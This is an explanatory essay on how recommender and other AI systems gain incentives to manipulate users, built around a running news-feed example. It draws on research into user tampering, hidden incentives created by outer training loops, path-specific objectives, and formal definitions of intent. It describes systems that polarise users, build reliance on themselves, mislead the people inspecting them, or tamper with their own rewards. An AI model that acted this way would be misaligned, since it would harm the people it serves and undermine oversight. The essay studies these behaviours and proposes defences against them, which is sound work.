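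However, the model has to stay frozen. If the company refits it in February to Ines's latest clicks and trains the feed on its total reward for both months, her interest affects the model and the model affects the reward, which restores the path from her interest to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that if the model is never refitted, a user who becomes interested in politics on her own would keep seeing very little of it. The company would want to update the model for such changes and ignore those the feed caused, but to tell them apart it would need an estimate of her natural preference shift.

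Some companies have been moving toward rewards for later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses on several parts of its service. One of its rewards is given when users start using the site for things beyond their established interests. A diagram of that system would presumably have a path through the user's interests, although a new interest might be a hobby the user is glad to have found.

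### What the graph leaves out

The diagram's arrows don't show how large an incentive is, or whether one exists for a given set of numbers. Over six days, varied stories earn Ines's feed 3 clicks and immigration stories earn 2.8. The feed does best with varied stories, which she clicks equally often whatever she thinks about immigration, so there is no incentive under the definition. Over seven days, immigration stories earn more, so there is an incentive. The diagram has a path through her interest in both cases. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method doesn't give the relative strength of incentives and requires knowing the causal structure first.

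Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, found a similar threshold for an AI adviser that can only talk. In his model, $\varepsilon_t$ is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each message $m_t$:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

$\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message builds it. If a fifth of someone's behaviour follows the advice, $\delta$ is 0 and $\eta(m_t)$ is 0.1, that fraction rises to 28 per cent in the next round. The adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round. Building reliance means giving up some approval now to get more later, so the adviser gains from it only if later rounds count for enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds,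 but does in sessions of sixteen. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check of how far each message changes her behaviour would miss it. The model covers only reliance, and Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

The definition also doesn't specify the direction of the influence, because it requires only that the two sides differ. Suppose sensational headlines make Ines tired of the news but get so many clicks that showing them is still the best policy. The feed would get even more clicks if it could show the headlines without tiring her. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her tiredness, even though its best policy makes her more tired.

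A path also does not show that a trained system will act on the incentive, because training may use too little data, stop too early or settle on a mediocre policy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls causal incentive analysis descriptive and notes that an incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans study user tampering, in which a recommender changes people's opinions through its suggestions to maximise long-term engagement. They ask separately whether an incentive to tamper exists and how it affects a trained system.

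Kasirzadeh and Evans note that a recommender's state typically records a user's recent clicks but not the interests behind them. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender is in the same state for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. They therefore add a variable for the user's hidden interests, $\theta^T$, with an arrow into it from each recommendation and an arrow out of it to later clicks.

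The resulting diagram contains paths they regard as safe, which run from a recommendation to recorded clicks to reward, and other paths that run through $\theta^T$. User tampering is "learnable", in their terms, if the system can increase its expected reward by affecting $\theta^T$ through one of these other paths. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy $\pi$ makes a different recommendation from $\pi'$, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations never changed preferences.

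This second definition is useful because it compares policies rather than arrows in a causal diagram, but it is broad. Suppose a feed avoids gruesome stories because they would put Ines off the news altogether. It behaves differently from a feed trained in a world where stories don't change anyone, so the definition counts it as exploiting user tampering. The definition also requires a difference in only one state, which two runs of the same training can produce by chance.

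To test whether a system would exploit the opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. A "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks centrist posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.2. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

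They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They used its simple form because, unlike the deep-learning versions common in industry, it provably converges to the best policy. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user.

With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts to the users, who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what he already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had not been trained on.

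The recommender gained little from polarising its user. A recommender that had identified a user as strongly left-wing and showed her only left-wing posts would average 12 clicks. If it instead spent the first half of the session showing posts she clicks with probability 0.1, and this was enough to bring her to the limit, it would average 1.5 clicks in the first half and 11.25 in the second, or 12.75 in total. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record. It performed about as well as the trained recommender without a strategy of polarising anyone. Yet they repeated the training several times, and it produced the polarising policy every time.

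The experiment shows that the best policy in this small world polarises people, and that an ordinary algorithm finds that policy. It doesn't show how often commercial recommenders have such an opportunity, because the experimenters wrote the rule that makes polarisation possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge this.

### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how short-sighted training can fail to prevent this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a feed changes the users whose clicks it has to predict.

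Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive may be present but hidden when the algorithm is short-sighted, and a change in the training procedure can then reveal it.

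To detect this, they built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner is almost certain to pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets $-0.5$ per round and one that always cooperates gets 0, but training counts only the current round, so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is giving up present reward to improve its future situation. A second test is a prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another number easier to predict later.

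Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that tunes the learning process. They used population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and the outer loop regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner is still short-sighted, but one that happened to cooperate in the last round has a higher reward in this one, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests.

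They failed even when the outer loop assessed one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperation and high reward are correlated because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating just before. Q-learning that counted only the current reward could fail in the same way without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the extra point goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it survive the outer loop's selection. Context swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with only ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In a news feed, context swapping would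 mean several recommenders taking turns with each user.

The remedy worked poorly in their simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't learn to benefit from changing users. Other researchers later reran this simulation with a training method meant to remove the incentive itself.

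A company that keeps whichever version of its feed earns the most money is running an outer loop, and the path test will miss the resulting incentive if the diagram shows only the inner training. This matters for newer methods that use the test as a guarantee. *MONA* (2025) proposes training each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. It proves that ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while the new method has them only over current states and rewards. The approval is one of the current rewards, so the proof doesn't rule out an incentive to impress the overseer.

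### Choosing the nodes

The result of the path test also depends on which variables the modeller includes in the diagram. With a one-day horizon, Ines's feed had no incentive to change her, because her interest affected only tomorrow's clicks. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) argues that such an incentive can exist even within a single interaction. People usually read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, and a post that makes them emotional may get more likes. If the diagram includes a node for Ines's mood while she reads, a path runs through it to today's reward, so the feed no longer passes the test.

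Merging nodes can also hide a path. The naive diagram that Kasirzadeh and Evans start from has no node for hidden interests, and every path runs through recorded states that the designers want the system to influence. It is also unclear which node should represent the decision. Ward and colleagues consider a case where people inspect a neural network's internal workings to give it better feedback. They argue that the decision is the network's internal activity rather than its output, because different feedback would retrain the internals, while the output would still follow from them in the same way. On that reading, the system has an incentive to mislead whoever inspects it.

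Looking inside a system might reveal which variables it uses. Carroll and colleagues cite work that found activity patterns in game-playing agents that corresponded to the status of the flag in capture-the-flag, and similar evidence that models trained on transcripts of a board game represent the board. An interest in immigration is harder to define than a flag or a board.

### A tutor that gains by changing its pupils

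Even with the right diagram, an engineer who counted every incentive to influence a person as manipulation would condemn any useful tutoring program, like the maths software mentioned earlier. Suppose the program's reward is a pupil's mark in a test at the end of term. With its best lessons she gets 80. If it gave the same lessons but her knowledge stayed as it would have been without teaching, she would get 50. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive over what she knows, for the same formal reason that the feed has one over Ines's interest. The company could remove the incentive by rewarding the program for the mark predicted by a frozen model of what she knew in September. But every lesson would then earn the same reward, so the program would have no incentive to teach her anything.

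Krueger and colleagues give a similar example, a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions and so changes how they drive. They call this shift desirable because it is aligned with the goal of fewer crashes, while a feed that changes its users is misaligned with the goal of predicting the interests they already have. This distinction depends on whose goal counts, because the company running Ines's feed wants clicks, and the change in her serves that goal.

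Two ways of narrowing the strict view both misclassify some cases. The first is to restrict it to preferences, which would exclude a maths tutor, who mainly changes beliefs. But a good literature teacher changes what pupils like to read, and a feed that made Ines believe in invented crimes could manipulate her without changing her preferences. The second is to count only cases where changing the person is a means to some further end. That would still count the tutor, because the pupil's knowledge is a means to the mark. Worse, it would exclude a propaganda program whose only goal was to change Ines's vote.

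The tutor could also manipulate the pupil. Instead of explaining fractions patiently, it might frighten her into studying by telling her that her parents will be ashamed of her. Both methods raise her mark by increasing what she knows, so a diagram with a single node for her knowledge has the same path for both. An engineer could add a node for her fear and forbid paths through it, but would first have to decide that fear is an unacceptable way to teach.

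## Can a system be trained to gain nothing from changing its user?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing any part of the world that its designer wants to protect. Training scores each action as if it had no effect on that part, and counts its other effects as usual. If the designer of a tutoring program protected the pupil's level of fear, the program would still earn reward for her mark, but not for any improvement that came from scaring her.

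### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part "delicate state". It is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. Ines's political interests are both. To reward the feed for changing them in the right direction, the company would have to write down which interests she ought to have.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. Sometimes the designers can't enforce a reward. For example, if the state is the program that computes the reward, a system that rewrites the program can also remove the punishment for rewriting it. The law may forbid a reward, as it might forbid rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. Designers may also leave a state out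 of one system's reward because another system relies on it as a measure of performance.

Removing a system's incentive to change a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are already influenced from many directions.

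That is a hypothesis, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. A single example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can disprove stability. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions harms it, and a system with no motive to harm it might still carry out that sequence by chance. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what the system is likely to do.

### Scoring an action without its effect on the user

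The method splits the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$, which is everything else. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. Leaving $Z$ out of the reward is therefore not enough. For example, a reward of one point per click doesn't include Ines's interest in immigration, but her interest still affects the reward through her clicks.

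Let $a$ be an action the feed might take, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy it expects to follow afterwards, and $U$ the total reward. The total effect of choosing $a$ instead of the default is

$$E[U_{\pi,a}] - E[U_{\pi,\bar a}].$$

The second term is the same for every candidate action, so an ordinary system that maximises reward also maximises this difference, which includes any reward gained by changing $Z$.

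A path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001, counts only the effects that travel along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows by which the action could reach the delicate state, whether directly or through the robust state. In place of the real delicate state they use $Z_{\bar a}$, the course it would have taken after the default action. The effect becomes

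$$E[U_{\pi,a,Z_{\bar a}}] - E[U_{\pi,\bar a}].$$

The second term again does not affect the choice, so the path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state had evolved as it would have under the default.

Suppose the default for Ines is a month of varied stories. Without the growth in her interest, a month of immigration stories scores 12 instead of 22. Varied stories score 15, so the feed shows those.

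The feed can't alter $Z_{\bar a}$, so the modified diagram has no path from the feed's decision through Ines's interest to its reward. A feed trained on this objective therefore has no instrumental control incentive over her interest. But the stories still affect Ines, because Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrow only in the calculation of the score. The objective doesn't require the feed to keep her interests constant or to avoid influencing them.

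### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved. Suppose an election raises Ines's probability of clicking an immigration story from 0.4 to 0.8 on the eleventh day of the month, whatever the feed has shown her.

With a policy baseline, the company picks a policy it trusts and simulates how her interest would change under it. The random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used to approximate natural preference shifts could be that policy. If the trusted policy is to show varied stories, the simulation includes the effect of the election, so the best schedule is ten days of varied stories followed by twenty of immigration stories. This schedule earns $10 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 0.8 = 21$ clicks. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled approach, but it requires a good simulator of both the feed and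 its users.

With a state baseline, the company instead writes a rule for how the delicate state tends to change. It might base this rule on surveys of how interest in immigration rises before elections. This needs less modelling, but the company has to know how the state usually changes.

The simplest choice is a fixed state, which holds her interest at its current value. The company needs only a record of that value. But a feed that planned the whole month using her interest on the first day would not account for the election and would earn 15 clicks. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed state where they expect relatively little change.

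Whichever approach the company uses, the estimate must not depend on the action it is scoring, even indirectly, because that would restore the path. It also must not depend on the policy that training is currently adjusting, because then the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

A default can satisfy both conditions and still be bad. Suppose the company makes its existing feed the default, and that feed shows immigration stories every day. Ines's interest in immigration then grows under the default, so immigration stories score 22 and varied stories 15. The new feed has no incentive to change her, but it will keep showing her immigration stories and change her in the same way the old one did. The mathematics can't determine which policy deserves trust or which parts of the world are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call the second question a complicated ethical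 decision.

### The barging example

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed at "on the path". The short way scores nothing with the person there, and barging doesn't help because the score excludes its effect on the person's position. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1.

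Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version with a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. On the next step, it holds the position fixed at "in the river", so it takes the short way and collects 10.

The researchers scored all three agents on a second measure, which subtracts 11 for barging and represents what the designers actually want. The agents were not trained on this measure.

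| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, error-prone | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The paper doesn't show how 1.43 was calculated. The expected reward is about 1.30 if a random action is equally likely to be any of the three, and about 1.45 if it is always one of the two unintended actions. Either way, the error-prone agent gets more than 1 only because it exploits its accidental actions.

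In this example, the designers could have penalised barging directly. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and say their method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty. Because the penalty is known here, they can check that the agent behaves well without it.

The error-prone agent adapts because it updates the fixed position before each decision. It scores each action with that position held constant over all later steps, so updating doesn't restore the incentive to change the user, whereas refitting a frozen preference model can.

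Farquhar and colleagues say that this kind of adaptation is often desirable, but it is less clearly so in a news feed. If a few random stories got Ines hooked on immigration news, the feed would take her new interest as its starting point and keep showing her stories about it.

### What experiments can't measure

The ice-cream world is a program, so its designers can calculate what would have happened after any action. A company with real users would have to estimate this, and experiments can't in general provide the answer over more than one step.

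Over a single step, the company might be able to train such a system. Suppose that today's story affects both whether Ines returns tomorrow and how interested she is in immigration. The company can estimate how the story affects her chance of returning, what her interest would be after the default story, and how often returning users with that level of interest click. It can measure these three things in different groups of users and combine the results, provided that the hidden factors behind each are independent.

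Over several days, Ines's return tomorrow has two effects. It leads to more clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes her to more stories, which change her interests by the day after, and the objective should leave that out. Suppose she would return after the immigration story but not after the default one. The calculation then depends on how she would click if she had returned tomorrow but had the interests she would have if she had stayed away. No experiment can observe this, because she can't both return and stay away.

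Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that this problem arises whenever something the action affects, such as her return, influences the outcome by both a permitted and a forbidden route. (The sentence in which Farquhar and colleagues describe this theorem contains a stray "not" that reverses its meaning.)

A simulator avoids the problem because it can replay the same simulated person, with the same random numbers, after a different action. With real people, the company needs assumptions about how each person would have responded to a different action. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) suggests that one natural set comes from the method Carroll and colleagues use to infer preferences from long click histories.

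Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of the default course removes the incentive, because the estimate doesn't depend on the feed's action. But if the estimate is badly wrong, the company will have trained its feed to suit a person unlike Ines.

### Swords and maces

The company also has to predict how someone with the default preferences would respond to each action, and there may be no examples to learn from. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises this problem for an earlier version of the idea. That version, proposed in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), rewards a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions.

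Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player. If a skilled opponent beats her with an expensive weapon, she may credit the weapon for the win and buy one. The designers don't want the system to gain by changing how she ranks the weapons, so they have it predict her purchases from her original ranking.

In the first version of the story, one possible opponent carries a plain longsword and the other a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. She learns that swords are useful whichever opponent she faces. The system predicts her purchase with her original ranking held fixed, so it expects her to buy the cheaper sword in both cases. The method works here because the system has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

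Then Armstrong and Gorman replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who watches a mace in action starts to learn how to use one, so her knowledge of the game changes along with her ranking. The system's data contain only players who saw the longsword, kept their ranking and bought a longsword, and players who saw the mace, learned to use it, ranked it higher and bought it. The system has to predict what a player would buy if she had learned about maces but kept her original ranking, and its data include no such player.

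Two theories fit the data equally well. In one, ranking determines purchases, and in the other, knowledge does. If the system learns the second theory, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces. A larger dataset might include a few of the missing players, but they could be very unusual. One might be an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

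The problem arises when two variables share mutual information, which means that knowing one helps you predict the other. Ines's knowledge of immigration policy probably grows with her interest in it. If the company protects only her interest, a model could predict her clicks from her knowledge instead, and the feed would behave much as before.

Carey and colleagues had warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. They suggested training the click model on users who had each seen only one post, so that its predictions couldn't include the effects of changed opinions. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that this would leave far less data to learn from and might make the recommendations much worse. The commenter also considers protecting the player's knowledge in addition to her ranking. Each additional protected variable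 makes the system less able to raise purchases, and a company that kept adding them could end up doing no better than if it picked opponents at random.

### Earlier methods as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a delicate state and a default for it. Most of these proposals address reward tampering, in which a system gains by interfering with whatever determines its reward. The table is based on their account.

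| Proposal | What the system should not gain by changing | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | Fixed state |
| Optimisation for the current reward function | The reward function | Fixed state |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | Policy baseline |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | The process that learns the reward function | What would have happened if the agent had not acted |
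| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | Policy baseline, with a second action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | The inputs the system learns from | Roughly a policy baseline, taken from parallel copies of the environment |

In decoupled approval, for instance, the agent takes one action and receives a reward for a different one, so it doesn't systematically benefit from taking an action that corrupts the reward.

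Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, weakens a learner's incentive to change its environment but doesn't remove it, because each learner returns to the same copy of the environment after a fixed number of steps. The copies also drift apart over time, whereas a proper baseline would start again from the current state at each decision.

The general idea dates from at least 2016. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. The example was a system that maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect it has through the program that computes that signal. A commenter on Taylor's post asked for a system that also reacts to events connected with the protected channel without trying to influence it. The error-prone agent does this on a small scale when it takes the short way after an accident.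 Farquhar and colleagues extend Taylor's idea to many time steps, with delicate and robust states that affect each other.

Each of these proposals makes a system safe only if the state it protects is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues ran their second experiment on the simulated news recommender in which context swapping had worked poorly. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each user type's loyalty determines how often its users visit.

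The simulation runs in 20 parallel environments for 2,000 steps. Population-based training, which takes place every ten steps, creates the incentive to change users, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a company may win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to reshape people's tastes.

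They tried all three kinds of default. For the fixed state, they scored recommenders against users' initial preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user came to like her favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, and loyalty changed as quickly as before. Training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping produced less drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

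None of the methods stopped the drift in users' preferences. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing users the same topics. Preferences in this simulation are therefore unstable, and removing the incentive to change them is not enough to protect them.

The experiment is good evidence that the incentive caused part of the drift, since the recommenders changed their users less without it and were about as accurate. It can't show how large that part would be on a real platform, because the drift depends on a rule the experimenters wrote. No published study appears to have tested path-specific objectives on a live recommender. MONA, the 2025 training method, has a similar aim but leaves future rewards out of training, whereas Farquhar and colleagues would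 keep them and correct them for changes in the delicate state.

### Influence without an incentive

In some cases, removing the incentive makes no difference to what a system does. One example is the version of Ines who clicks immigration stories with probability 0.6 at first, and 0.8 once she has seen five of them. The path-specific feed scores stories using the interest she would have after a month of varied stories, so a month of immigration stories scores $30 \times 0.6 = 18$, compared with 15 for varied stories. It therefore shows her immigration stories every day, just as an ordinary feed would. Her interest still grows, and she ends up clicking $5 \times 0.6 + 25 \times 0.8 = 23$ times.

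Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying case, in which the content a user finds most interesting, given her current view of the world, would also radicalise her. A feed optimised only for her present interests would still show it to her. They suggest using Armstrong and Gorman's work on mutual information to model such cases, since earning clicks and changing the user are linked.

This case also weakens the argument that political beliefs are stable because they have already withstood competing influences. Campaigners and newspapers pull people in different directions, so their effects may partly cancel out. A feed that always picks what a user finds most interesting could push her the same way every day, without anyone intending it.

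In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, one of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives* agreed that a system may influence something it has no incentive to control. The researchers had changed the term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects. He argued that when two variables share information, a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected one.

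Carey defines a separate concept for influence of either kind, the impact incentive. A system has an impact incentive on a variable $W$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ by more than some threshold $c$:

$$E\left[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\right] > c,$$

where $\delta$ measures distance. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the system's decision can affect both $W$ and the reward, even if $W$ itself has no effect on the reward. The stories that Ines's feed chooses affect her interest and also earn its reward. The company can therefore change how it calculates the reward, but the diagram will still admit an impact incentive as long as the stories affect both.

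Carey also gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, where the distinction between an incentive and a side effect depends on how an engineer describes the system. Suppose a program uses Q-learning to choose actions over two steps. If the engineer describes the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it may gain by changing the state of the world between the steps. If she describes it as a function that picks the action with the highest estimated value, its effect on that state is only a side effect. The program is the same either way, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to its goal. A diagram with no forbidden path is therefore weak evidence of safety unless there is good reason to describe the system that way.

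A penalty can limit side effects because it applies to any change in the user, whatever the cause. But it also makes the reward depend on the delicate state, which gives the system a new incentive to control that state. Suppose Ines becomes interested in immigration because a friend starts working with refugees. A feed that loses points when her interests differ from her January ones can gain by steering her back to football. A feed trained on a path-specific objective would have no incentive to do this.

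Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives when the concern is that a system will deliberately change people, and penalties when the designers know how the variable should behave. For example, a company might want its recommender to protect users from political extremists who post on the platform, so the system's objective must take into account what happens to users' opinions.

A penalty can also be easier to estimate, because the company doesn't need to know what any particular person would have become. It can run an ordinary experiment with two groups and compare the distribution of interests among users of its feed with the distribution under a baseline policy. However, this comparison would miss a feed that turned half of its left-wing users right-wing and an equal number of its right-wing users left-wing, because the distribution would stay the same.

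## When does an AI system intend to influence someone?

A system can have an incentive to change someone and still change her by accident. For example, a feed that is still trying out stories at random might show Ines immigration stories five days in a row and get more clicks the following week. Researchers use intent to distinguish this feed from one that shows the same stories because of their effect on her.

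Some laws depend on the same distinction. A trader commits "spoofing" by placing orders she means to cancel, to give other traders a false picture of demand. An honest trader who changes her mind may place and cancel the same orders. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that when the trader is an algorithm, it is unclear whether an offence has happened, because the law has no account of what an algorithm intends.

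### The definition that Carroll and colleagues dropped

The first version of the survey by Carroll and colleagues, from March 2023, contains a definition of manipulation that the published version lacks. It defines manipulation as intentional and covert behaviour in which a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to alter a person or another agent. This definition includes three of their four features of manipulation and leaves out harm.

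The words "as if" mean that nobody has to know how the system works inside. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a lookup table, a stored list of situations and responses. A table filled with a perfect planner's outputs would behave exactly like the planner, and they would accept that the table can be understood as reasoning.

But the "as if" criterion is too broad, because any behaviour would maximise some reward. A feed that shows Ines random stories acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to keep her interests broad. So someone has to decide which incentives to consider and how consistently a system must follow one to count as pursuing it.

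In the published version, Carroll and colleagues drop the phrase and instead discuss the difficulties of including or excluding each feature. They say that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or on how much of it manipulation requires. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) quoted the dropped phrase as an example of how researchers avoid making claims about AI intentions, and objected that its meaning isn't clear. Their own definition is an attempt to make the phrase precise.

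### Intentions as reasons

Ward and colleagues started from a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, you intend an outcome if you would have acted differently had your action made no difference to it. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

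The basic idea fails if Louis wants both of them dead. A bomb that couldn't hurt Rufus would still be worth planting for Sibella's sake, and the other way round, so Louis would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. They look for a smallest set $O$ such that, if everything in it were already going to turn out as action $a$ would make it turn out, some alternative would be at least as good:

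$$E[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} E\left[u(a',\, O \leftarrow o_a)\right].$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility, $o_a$ denotes the values that $a$ would give to the outcomes in $O$, and $REF(a)$ is the reference set of alternatives against which the modeller compares $a$. When Louis wants both deaths, the smallest set contains both, so he intends both. When he cares only about Rufus's death, the smallest set contains only that death, so he does not intend Sibella's.

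Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to bring about a particular result if it intends to affect the outcome and that result is the best one it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the best result she considers possible, so she intends it, even if the patient dies during the operation.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on which variables the modeller chooses. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner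 accept this and say that intention is "very much model dependent".

### The test by Ward and colleagues

Ward and colleagues adapt the idea to policies and causal influence diagrams. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its policy if there is another policy that would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

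Formally, let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$E_{\pi}\left[U\right] \le E_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi} \mid W}\right]$$

and both $Y$ and $W$ are as small as they can be. $U$ is the total reward. $W$ is a collection of settings for each outcome in $Y$, where a setting is one way that all the chance events in the model could turn out. The right-hand side is the reward that the alternative would earn if, in those settings, the outcomes in $Y$ came out as they would have under $\pi$.

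Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that gets a reward of 1 if a viewer watches and 0 if he doesn't. Half of viewers prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender identifies each viewer's preference from his past choices. It can offer comedy, drama or something addictive. Viewers watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive, so two policies get a reward of 1 every time. The helpful policy gives each viewer what he prefers, and the addictive policy gives everyone addictive content.

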